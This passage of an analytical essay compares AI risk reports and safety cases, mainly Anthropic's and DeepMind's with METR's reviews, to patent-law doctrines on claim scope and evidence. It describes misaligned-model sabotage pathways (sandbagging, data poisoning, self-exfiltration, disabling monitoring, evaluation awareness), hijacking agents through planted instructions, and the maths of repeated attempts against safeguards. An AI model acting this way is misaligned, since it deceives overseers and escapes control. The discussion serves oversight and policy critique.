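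Claims about monitoring can also be too broad. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update*, a risk assessment of Mythos Preview. Three days later it issued a corrected version, which clarified, among other changes, that Anthropic had tried to defeat only one key component of the system that monitored training. The correction made the claim more accurate, but the other components remained untested.

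Anthropic's search for past hacking incidents had a similar problem. The company first looked through about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of test the search covered, or whether it could affirm that there were no other incidents. There was a fourth incident, from January 2026. While preparing material for METR, Anthropic discovered that the first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automated scan passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

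"We found three incidents" was true of the transcripts Anthropic had searched, but it would have been false as a count of all incidents. Nobody could have told the difference without knowing which transcripts the search had left out.

### Which model versions a claim covers

A new version of a model can invalidate a claim even if the rest of the deployment stays the same. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried to specify in advance which versions their claim covered. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a later catastrophe through harmful actions of their own. Most of their evidence concerned Claude Opus 4, the model they had studied most closely.

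Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report includes a section on its "scope of applicability" because its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 was also meant to apply to later models with similar capabilities and risk profiles. The conclusion was extended to Claude Opus 4.1 but not to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so being smaller was not enough for a model to qualify.

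The conclusion depended on four things, and the team warned that substantially weakening any one of them could substantially increase the risk:

- Opus 4 had limited abilities, especially on long and complex tasks.
- It showed no sign of consistent, dangerous goals.
- It resembled earlier models that Anthropic knew well.
- Anthropic had some monitoring and security in place, though with gaps.

The behavior of the 4.5 models cast doubt on the tests behind some of these points. Late in the outside review, both models showed evaluation awareness, which the team described in a footnote as an early warning that models might learn to subvert its alignment tests.

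Anthropic also trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 differently from Opus 4. Opus 4's training had probably discouraged it from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. Anthropic moved away from this with the newer models, hoping to rely more on what their reasoning showed. This was an improvement, but it meant that evidence about Opus 4's reasoning did not automatically apply to the newer models.

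The argument from earlier models gets weaker as the differences between versions grow. In its April 2026 update, Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview than for earlier models, because ability had increased more since Claude Opus 4.6 than it had between previous releases. Anthropic had also tried to train misaligned models on purpose, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. But those experiments used much weaker models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this limited its confidence that the findings applied to Mythos Preview.

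The same update is a good example of stating which deployment a claim covers. Anthropic's own staff used Mythos Preview heavily, including as an autonomous agent, and the model had no permission to manage access controls. Outside the company, only a small group of customers could use it, so Anthropic left harm from external use out of the assessment. Anyone who later proposed a public release could see that the assessment did not cover it.

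Developers can also restate their claims for each version. Anthropic prepared a new sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said that the model had the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 and gave a new rating for the risk from misalignment.

Safeguards change between model versions too. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to block far fewer harmless questions, and checked that it still generally blocked harmful ones. Without that check, Anthropic's tests of the safeguard would have covered only the old classifier, even though the model's name and weights had not changed.

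### How claims expire

Part of the pilot report's argument was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those requiring "more than tens of minutes of autonomous action". A model that often makes obvious mistakes is likely to fail at a long act of sabotage or get caught trying, so fairly simple safeguards can be enough.

In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that publicly available models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The pilot report used a different measure, and a model that fails half its 27-hour tasks is hardly reliable at them. But the gap between tens of minutes and 27 hours is far too large for the difference in measures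 to explain. The pilot report's statement still fairly describes Opus 4 in 2025, but a developer can no longer use it to support a claim about the best current models.

METR also found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would increase them about tenfold in a year. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched includes a margin for a year of improvement, so it would need to hold for a model that could manage tasks about ten times as long. A case that held only up to a fourfold increase would last about seven months.

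Reviews also go out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August report and appeared on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the time the review appeared, METR's own trend implied that time horizons had roughly doubled since July.

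New evidence can also make a claim outdated even if the model hasn't changed. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" instead of the assessment's "very low". By August, after the hacking incidents, Anthropic had raised its rating to "low".

A patent usually expires on a date anyone can calculate from its filing, but nobody can calculate when a safety claim will stop being true. Developers can set a date for the next review and name the events that would end the claim sooner. Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would invalidate its case. They pointed out that companies are trying to improve some of the abilities that would undermine it, such as situational awareness, because these also make a model more useful. Anthropic's April update had a section on observations that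 could change its assessment. Such a list works only if someone is responsible for watching for those observations and has the authority to restrict the model when one appears.

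## Claims that reach beyond the threat model

In the United States, a safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood 15 minutes of attack on its door by testers with common tools. A safe rated TL-30x6 has withstood 30 minutes on any of its six sides. A buyer who expects thieves to have a whole weekend can see that neither rating covers that case.

A threat model limits a claim about AI in the same way. It specifies who might cause harm, what skill and resources they have, how many times they can try, which route they use, and how bad the result would be. Suppose a developer pays ten chemistry students to spend a day trying to get forbidden instructions out of a chatbot, and all ten fail. That is evidence about amateurs who have one day and use the chat window. If the developer then announces that "nobody can misuse the chatbot", the claim also covers a professional who has a month, a group that pools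 what it learns, and an employee who can run the model without its filters. It covers every route to misuse, much as Morse's eighth claim covered every way of using electric current to print characters at a distance.

### Repeated attempts

Developers can easily leave out the number of attempts. If a safeguard fails with probability q on each independent try, the chance that it fails at least once in k tries is

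1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

For a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 tries, this gives:

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

"The safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts" can be true of a single try but is misleading about an attacker who keeps trying, and equally so about a thousand people who try once each. To claim that an attacker with 1,000 tries has less than a 5% chance of success, the developer needs a failure rate below about 1 in 19,500 per try. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 58,000 tests without a failure, even if the attacker's prompts work no better than the test prompts.

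The claims in *Wands* met the enablement requirement partly because anyone who kept screening could expect to find a suitable antibody. Similarly, an attacker who keeps trying can expect to find an attack that works.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who repeats the same failed request gains little, while one who learns from each failure does better than the table's figures. The developer can also cut the attempts short by closing accounts. If it notices 1% of failed attempts and closes the account each time, the attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is only about 9%, however long they are willing to continue. With ten accounts, that chance rises to about 61%, so a claim that relies on closing accounts also depends on how hard it is to open new ones.

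Detecting an attacker often requires looking at many requests together. According to the security-blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because a hacking campaign or weapons project may consist of requests that each look harmless. Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers only by comparing many requests over time.

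The number of successes an attacker needs also matters. Anthropic argues that someone building a biological weapon would need help repeatedly over weeks. If that means ten separate successes, and each try has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance, the probability of getting all ten within 1,000 tries is about 1 in 9 million. But an attacker who finds one reliable way round a safeguard can use it again, so the later successes may take almost no effort. Thezvi also doubts that every attacker needs sustained help. A group may be stuck on one problem, and a single good answer could be enough.

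### From safeguard tests to an estimate of risk

A record of failed attacks does not show how much harm to expect. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* outlines a way to connect the two, developed with MIT and the AI safety groups Redwood Research and MATS. The collaborators wrote an example safety case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help people do serious harm.

1. A red team tries to get round the safeguards, and the developer estimates how much effort a malicious user would need. Testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the team can test them separately and combine the results.
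2. The developer puts this estimate into an "uplift model", together with tests of what the assistant can do and assumptions about who might misuse it. The uplift model estimates how far the extra effort would deter real attackers.
3. After release, the developer keeps measuring the risk, for example by paying people to report ways round the safeguards. If the estimate rises above a limit chosen in advance, it improves the safeguards or changes the deployment.

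To illustrate the middle step with invented numbers, suppose that 100 people a year attempt some crime. An unguarded assistant would raise their success rate from 1% without AI to 5%. The red team finds that beating the safeguards takes 50 hours. Anyone who gives up sooner has the same 1% chance as without AI.

| People who persist for 50 hours | Expected successes a year | Successes added by the assistant |
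|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The red team's result is the same in every row, but the risk depends on how many people would persist, which no test of the safeguards can measure. If somebody publishes a quick way around the safeguards, the last row applies immediately, because nobody would need 50 hours any more.

Other assumptions also limit the claim. What took the red team 50 hours may take someone more skilled five. Adding up the effort needed to beat each safeguard overstates the total if the same technique beats several of them. AISI expects new methods to emerge after release and more people to try them, so the claim lasts only as long as the developer can find and fix weaknesses quickly. The example concerns people who use the assistant, so it provides no estimate for someone who steals the model and runs it without safeguards.

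An explicit calculation lets a critic see which number to dispute. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic made a rougher estimate for well-resourced groups that might develop a biological weapon much worse than COVID-19. According to thezvi, Anthropic gave each group a 1–10% chance of making an attempt, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5–20% chance of release per decade. The highest figures multiply to 0.2% per group and the lowest to 0.0005%. Anthropic put the overall risk per decade at 1 in 50 on the high side, and cited estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Both totals match these products if there are exactly ten groups. With 30 groups, the high estimate would be about 6%.

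Thezvi asks how many groups Anthropic had in mind, and whether the chance of success can be a fixed number when it depends on how much the AI helps. Groups that expect to succeed are also more likely to try, so better AI could raise several of the figures at once.

### Whether a list of threats is complete

Even a careful estimate for every listed threat leaves out threats that nobody listed. The August report names eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, which fall into four pairs. The model could:

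- hold back effort across safety research in general, or undermine particular pieces of it
- hide weaknesses in computer code, or poison training data, to help later misaligned models
- copy itself to outside computers, or keep running inside Anthropic without permission
- undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

Anthropic divides the total risk into three parts:

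total risk = listed pathways + other pathways + misalignment that someone engineers on purpose.

For the listed pathways, it considers how likely each kind of misalignment is, how much harm would result, and what fraction of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. It argues that engineered misalignment is a low risk because few people would have a motive, and anyone who tried would struggle to avoid detection.

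Anthropic makes its argument about other pathways under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". The company says it searched carefully for ways misalignment could end in catastrophe, and that these eight cover the possibilities it could think of. It argues that each is either unlikely or something it would detect and stop in time. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the search was to find a pathway that belonged on the list.

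Thezvi considers the list useful and necessary but rejects the conclusion. He compares the list with a held-out test set, which is a set of examples that developers put aside while building a system so that they can test it fairly later. Anthropic prepared its defences with these eight pathways in mind, so its arguments about them are weak evidence of how it would handle a surprise. He also objects that Anthropic repeatedly picks the clearest version of a danger, shows that this version is unlikely, and concludes that the danger as a whole is unlikely.

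Events in 2026 support the objection. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February for Claude Opus 4.6, already listed the same eight pathways, along with a short section on others. None of the eight covers the attacks on outsiders' computers that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating in August. So in practice, Anthropic allowed for dangers that its list did not describe.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that outside reviewers draw up their own pathways to harm and compare them with the developer's. Their pathways for DeepMind's Gemini include a gradual one that doesn't require any model to have a hidden goal. In it, staff come to rely too heavily on AI and let safety checks decay, leaving weaknesses for a later model to exploit.

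Comparing two lists can also give a rough idea of how many pathways both have missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If a developer lists eight pathways, an independent team lists ten, and four appear on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 10 / 4 = 20. The two teams have found 14 between them, which leaves about six. The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to think of the obvious threats. A team that has read the developer's list first will repeat more of it, making the list look more complete than it is.

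### Whether severe harm requires stealth

A threat model can also be too narrow about what an attacker needs. DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro rested partly on the premise that a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found no worked examples or formal threat modelling behind it and called it an intuitive analogy.

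They offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a damaging change to a powerful system, even though nobody at the company was hiding anything.

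DeepMind's case didn't define severe harm, so whether these incidents qualify depends on the definition used. The reviewers adopted their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. CrowdStrike's update meets that definition, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the required amount. In other work, DeepMind has described severe harm as harm serious enough to affect humanity significantly, and it could argue that neither incident was that bad.

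Both incidents were also accidents, while DeepMind's premise was about deliberate sabotage. They are still a fair test of whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. If a harmful change can get past the controls by mistake, someone who wants the harm can submit the same change and, if questioned, call it a mistake.

Famous accidents are a weak guide to how likely sabotage is to succeed, because they are the ones that controls missed, and nobody counts those that controls prevented. Suppose a company's reviewers catch 99% of dangerous changes. Among the thousands of changes its staff make, a dangerous one will probably get through eventually and put the company in the news, but a saboteur with a single try has only a 1% chance of getting through.

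But a model may get more than one try. If its failed attempts look like ordinary bugs, the reviewers will correct them and let it continue, and after 100 attempts its chance of at least one success is again about 63%. The model might then need only modest skill at making sabotage look like carelessness. Some sabotage does need lasting concealment, such as distorting years of safety research, but the CrowdStrike failure caused damage even though everyone noticed it immediately.

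DeepMind could narrow its premise to say that *long-running* sabotage requires exceptional stealth, and address sudden damage separately by restricting what the model may change without approval. The reviewers found a similar overclaim in the premise that a model needs at least "basic" situational awareness to cause severe harm. The papers DeepMind cited supported the view that situational awareness is relevant to safety and comes in degrees, but they did not establish that "basic" is the minimum.

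### Threats that combine several causes

Developers usually assess threats by category, and both assessments can miss a threat that belongs to two categories. DeepMind's safety framework covers misuse by people, automated AI research and misalignment. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the Gemini case was meant to cover a person misusing a scheming model, or whether it was meant to cover harm from plain mistakes.

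Suppose a dishonest employee gives a misaligned model access to the company's logs so that it can help conceal a fraud, and the model uses that access to switch off its own monitoring. A safety case about misuse might assume that the model will refuse or report such a request, while a separate case about misalignment might assume that staff will report a model that behaves suspiciously. Each assumption may be reasonable on its own, but both fail here, so even together the two cases provide no support for a claim about this threat.

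Anthropic defined its misalignment threat differently in February and August 2026. February's *Sabotage Risk Report* excluded threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central part, but included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". In August, according to thezvi, Anthropic excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code. The eight pathways stayed the same, so a reader comparing the two ratings could easily overlook the change.

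Thezvi considers the exclusion of incidental harm a serious gap. He points to failures at OpenAI that led up to an AI agent's attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Most of the harm he saw there was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training process. He also objects to Anthropic's treatment of engineered misalignment. Someone could plant a flaw in a model for a limited purpose and cause far worse harm than they intended, even though few people may want to cause a catastrophe.

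Anthropic did examine one mixed case, in which an outsider plants instructions in material read by an agent that is exempt from the biological filters, and so hijacks the agent. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, it considered serious help with a weapon by this route extremely unlikely, partly because anyone who could hijack such agents reliably could also make them do ordinary work for free, and nobody is known to have done so on a significant scale. This is good evidence against a large, dependable operation, but weaker evidence against one determined group, which would need far fewer successes and would have strong reasons to keep them secret.

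### Changes to the definition of a threat

A company can change the scope of its claims by redefining the threat, without changing the model or the tests. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that helps people develop new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

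Under the new test in Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to carry out a whole weapons project that, with nothing better than the AI of 2023, would require recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists. The weapon must be capable of causing an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic describes the team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, and suggests "hundreds" as the number of leading specialists.

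Anthropic made the change in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". The old wording was vague, since a good textbook might significantly help a weapons team. Though critical of much of the August report, Thezvi is not very worried about AI that only makes such teams somewhat faster. He worries mostly about extreme acceleration and about people becoming able to do things they could not do before.

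But the new wording covers only one way AI could increase the danger. If a model doubles the chance of success for a team that already has a specialist, it has replaced nobody, so the threshold does not cover the extra risk. Thezvi accepts replacing experts as a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that one. He also wants companies to meet a much higher bar before they loosen a threshold, especially when a model is about to cross it.

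According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported in August that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the threshold under its new definition. Under the old definition, a company that accepted that its models may give such uplift would have struggled to claim that they were below the threshold. Anthropic could have made the two periods comparable by reporting its August result under both definitions.

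In July 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI tools, but the tools keep it at that former rate. They have doubled the pace from what it would have been, but the observed pace is unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect the start of progress that keeps accelerating. That is a sensible reason, but "below the threshold" now covers cases where AI contributes a great deal to progress.

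### Excluded threats and unnoticed threats

A developer doesn't have to cover every threat, provided that readers can see which ones it left out. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a foreign state from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. ASL-3 is the set of protections it applies to its most capable models. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a widely usable way around the safeguards than from theft. It also reasoned that the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not change the risk much.

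The August 2026 report also excludes the most capable state attackers from its scope, on the grounds that no frontier developer can currently stop them. This is an honest limit on the security claim, but it doesn't remove the threat. Thezvi objects to the exclusion because the theft of Model 2, Anthropic's strongest internal model, would be extremely bad.

The reasons for an exclusion can also weaken over time. As Anthropic improves its filters and customer checks, misusing the public service gets harder, so stealing a model becomes more attractive by comparison. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists this among the trends that the company expects to make its models harder to protect. Progress against misuse therefore weakens part of the 2025 argument for excluding theft.

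Readers cannot allow for a threat that the developer never noticed, as when Anthropic overlooked its contractor platforms in its general risk report of February. Outside reviewers can find some of these omissions by examining the argument. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found one in the same report, which had missed the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. METR could see this without secret information, but a reviewer would have needed a list of everyone with access to the models to notice that the contractor platforms were missing.

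Anthropic knows the threat of hacking well but does not rate it in its risk reports. Thezvi understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with it anyway. A line marked "hacking: not assessed" beside the other ratings would at least prevent a hurried reader from assuming the risk was low.

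## What the document must disclose, and by what date

Outsiders can check a safety claim only against what the developer discloses. They also have to decide whether to count evidence that appears only once the model is in use. Patent law has firm rules on both points.

### Written description

To meet the enablement requirement, a patent must allow a skilled reader to make everything it claims. US law also requires a written description showing that, by the filing date, the inventor had already invented what the patent claims. The full Federal Circuit confirmed in *Ariad v. Eli Lilly* (2010) that the two requirements are separate.

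The inventors in that case had discovered NF-κB, a protein that switches on genes in the body's immune response. Because that response can become harmful, they applied in April 1989 for a patent on reducing NF-κB activity in cells. The disputed claims covered the use of any substance that had this effect. The specification suggested three kinds of molecule that might work, but reported no experiment in which any of them did. A jury still found that the patent was valid and that Eli Lilly had infringed it.

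The Federal Circuit reversed the verdict. The specification gave example structures for one kind of molecule, the "decoys", but connected them to the claimed result only by predicting that NF-κB would bind to them, which the court called "a mere mention of a desired outcome". Ariad, the drug company that brought the case with Harvard, MIT and the Whitehead Institute, objected that this rule hurts universities, whose discoveries often come before any practical use. The court accepted that some incentive might be lost, but answered that patents on research plans also discourage the people who could finish the work.

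A specification can enable something without describing it. Suppose a chemist describes a methyl compound, and any skilled reader could make the related propyl and butyl compounds by the same process. If nothing in the specification indicates that the chemist had invented those too, the patent can't claim them. The reverse can also happen, when a specification gives a compound's exact structure but no way to make it.

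The court's test is "possession as shown in the disclosure". The inventor need not have built anything, because a sufficiently definite description can be enough. But a working prototype doesn't help an inventor who left it out of the specification. Applicants must also make clear which results are only predicted. The USPTO tells them to describe expected results in the present or future tense, never the past, and cites an inventor who admitted using the past tense for experiments he had never performed.

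For a safety document, the nearest equivalent to enablement is giving enough detail for an outside expert to repeat the developer's tests. The equivalent of written description is showing that the developer ran them. If a developer tests a chatbot only in English, the document doesn't support a claim about Spanish speakers, even if it explains the method well enough for anyone to repeat the test in Spanish. The patent rule about tenses would also help, because "our monitors review agents' actions" could describe either a working system or a plan.

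### The filing-date rule

Courts judge both requirements as of the filing date. An applicant may reword the claims while the USPTO is considering them, but may not add new matter, meaning information that the original application did not contain. In a 1938 Supreme Court case about engine pistons, the original application described a part called a web as "extremely rigid". The patent owner later claimed flexible webs and lost, because the original application had not described that invention. Without this rule, someone could file a vague application, wait for others to work out the details, and then claim the results.

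Much of the outcome in *Ariad* depended on the filing date, which the jury had fixed as April 1989. The company relied on a DNA sequence that the inventors first disclosed in 1991 and on a 1990 publication that reported success with decoys, but neither could count because both came after that date.

According to the USPTO, an applicant may still submit experiments done after the filing date to show that the invention works. The experimenters must have used only the specification's guidance and what the field knew at that date, and the results must match the breadth of the claim. An expert may also use a later publication to explain how much skilled people knew at the filing date.

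Later failures can count against a patent. In *In re Wright* (1993), an inventor had made a vaccine against one bird virus and in 1983 applied for claims that extended to all RNA viruses. The examiner pointed out that in 1988 scientists still could not make a vaccine against HIV, an RNA virus. If experts could not do it in 1988, they could not have done it in 1983 with less knowledge. A later success doesn't help the inventor in the same way, because it may depend on something learned after the application.

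### Two reviews that relied on later evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low", mainly because of a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) agreed with the rating, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It relied on later evidence from outside Anthropic, namely its own test results for Claude Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately sent METR examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. This material helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence to agree with the rating.

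METR (2026) took a similar position on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", and was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability.

METR's own tests resemble the experiments that a patent applicant may submit after filing, because they measured the same model that Anthropic had released. The weeks without incident after the release are a different kind of evidence, available only because Anthropic had already taken the risk that its report was supposed to assess.

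Quiet weeks of public use are also much stronger evidence about some dangers than others. Suppose that a model has either a 10% or a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. Five weeks without one are about 99% likely in the first case and 99.99% likely in the second, so observing them barely helps to distinguish the two. A model that was waiting for a better opportunity would also behave well for five weeks. But if a model could automate a whole field of research, many users would try to make it do so. If there were an 80% chance that somebody would publicly succeed within three months, three months without a public success would be five times as likely if the model lacked the ability as if it had it. METR's reliance on public use is therefore easier to defend for automated research than for sabotage.

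The absence of reported incidents is also weak evidence if nobody has looked carefully for them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, so that arguments about not finding any would be more convincing. Anthropic's later search for hacking incidents supports that advice, because it at first missed one from January 2026.

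### Judging a claim at release and judging it now

The right evidence for assessing a safety claim depends on the purpose of the assessment. To decide whether a developer was entitled to make the claim, assessors should use what the developer knew, or should have found out, by the day it first relied on the claim. That day may come before the public release, since staff often use a model first. To decide whether people should keep using the model, assessors should use all the evidence now available.

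| What emerges later | Was the claim justified at the time? | Should people keep using the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes tests it had already run | The developer had more support than it showed | Relevant |
| Outsiders run new tests on the same model | The results bear on whether the claim was true, not on whether the developer had support for it | Relevant |
| Months pass without a known incident | Irrelevant | Relevant, but weak evidence about rare harms |
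| Someone discovers that a safeguard was already off | Counts against the claim | Relevant until the developer fixes it |
| Someone invents a new attack | Irrelevant, unless the claim covered future attacks | Relevant |

The fourth row resembles *Wright*, because what was discovered was already true when the developer made its claim. Anthropic treated the gap in its biological filters this way when it raised its rating for February from "very low" to "low".

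On automated research, METR found that Anthropic had not justified its "very low" risk rating in February, but that by May there was good reason to accept it. Withdrawing Opus 4.6 in May because of the weak argument would have deprived users of a model that METR considered very low-risk. Excusing the argument because nothing had gone wrong would have encouraged developers to release first and look for evidence afterwards. When a report is weak but the model now looks safe, the sensible remedy is to correct the report and require a better one before the next release.

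Developers ought to correct their safety documents, so a complete ban on new matter would be harmful here. They can get most of the benefit of a ban by dating each version and keeping the old ones public. METR publishes two versions of its reviews, one of the report as Anthropic first submitted it and one that allows for later changes, and recommends the first. For the sabotage report, Anthropic's changes between 11 February and 3 March led METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. METR's 2025 review, however, covered only the final version of the pilot report. An earlier draft of that review listed six significant issues and the published one listed three, so a reader cannot tell exactly how strong the argument was at the start.

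Some answers never reached the document. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) labels several objections "resolved by private correspondence". One concerned a test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it. Anthropic explained in its report that it had little confidence in the result because the testers had not got the model's best performance, but it left out the score. Anthropic told METR privately that the score was low, and METR withdrew the objection. Under the rule in *Ariad*, that answer would not have counted until it was in the document. Anthropic did add information on this point to the March version.

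### Evidence too dangerous to publish

An inventor can keep an invention secret by going without a patent. AI developers have a harder choice, because publishing the questions they use to test whether a model will help with biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon.

Patent law's deposit rule for microbes comes close to a solution. A written description isn't always enough for a reader to obtain a particular microbe, so an inventor may deposit a sample in a public depository. The inventor can do this after the filing date, as long as the patent has not yet issued. A developer could similarly deposit its test material with a trusted body, but only approved reviewers would have access to it.

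Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a system of this kind for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would list every safety claim in the paper and assign each to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who can check the evidence | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, using published prompts, code, grading rules and model version | As much as the results support |
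| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, with a summary for the public | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the developer | Background information only |

Vishwarupe and colleagues apply right-scaling most strictly in the restricted tier. A claim whose evidence nobody can check may stay in the paper, but the authors can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. This will sometimes weaken a true and well-supported claim. Patent law tolerates the same drawback when it disregards an inventor's private notebook.

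Each claim would also need a scope statement covering four things:

- which version of the system the authors tested, and whether they had relaxed its refusals
- whether the test took place offline or in real use
- which other components were present, such as monitoring or human review
- what remains uncertain, including the grader's error rate and the model's ability to recognise a test.

An invented submission shows how the tiers work. Its main claim is that a model stays below a threshold for help with weapons, based on 2,400 unpublished prompts. The panel can see the prompts, and other qualified researchers can apply to see them. The panel finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, but notes that the submission includes no test of the model as an agent and no check of whether the model recognised that it was being tested. The automated grader also disagreed with human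 graders on about 8% of a sample. At that rate, about 190 of the 2,400 grades would differ from a human's, which could matter a great deal if the threshold depends on a few successes. A second claim, about a public set of prompts, goes in the public tier. A third, which reports 90 days of use without escalating incidents, goes in the restricted tier and can't be used to justify a release.

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections. One is that dangerous material must stay secret. They reply that medical ethics boards and classified peer review already examine sensitive material in confidence. Another is that a repeatable test is still weak evidence about real use, where conditions differ. They agree that repeatability doesn't remove this uncertainty, but argue that the scope statement makes it traceable. To guard against the panel leaking material or becoming too friendly with developers,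 they propose fixed terms, access logs, and recusal for anyone who has worked with the authors in the past five years.

The other two objections concern whether companies would take part. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies seek the prestige of peer review, and that a company unable to show its evidence even in confidence has revealed something about its claim. This reply is persuasive for conference papers but less so for risk reports and system cards, which companies publish on their own websites without a conference's approval. The proposed pilot is also small, covering at most five papers per review cycle. Companies could immediately adopt the claim list and scope statement for their own reports, since neither requires a secret panel.

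### Judging what a developer has blacked out

METR has already reviewed secret evidence for Anthropic, and it assesses the company's redactions by four criteria:

1. Scope: what kind of information the developer removed, and how much.
2. Justification: whether the stated reasons are good ones.
3. Balance: whether the redactions weigh the developer's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency.
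4. Materiality: whether the missing information affects any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The public version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report had five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to "intellectual property protection" and one to public safety. METR found that one of the first four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the passage redacted for public safety also concerned operational security. It concluded that publishing any of the five would have disadvantaged Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little disadvantage.

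Materiality matters most to readers deciding how far to trust the public version. In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic redacted its estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. METR considered the redaction appropriate but found the estimate material, because it helped rule out a sudden jump in ability. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic disclosed in the public version that it had shared such an estimate with METR. Readers then knew that part of the argument depended on a number they couldn't see, which METR had seen but couldn't directly verify.

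These criteria apply only to passages that a developer wrote and then removed. The February section on automated research had no redactions for METR to assess, yet it relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and the full survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out. A developer can therefore publish a report that has no redactions but omits most of its evidence. A list of claims with the evidence for each would expose such omissions.

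### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The companies fell into three clusters, averaging about 75, 35 and 15, with IBM at the top (Stanford University, 2025). Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*).

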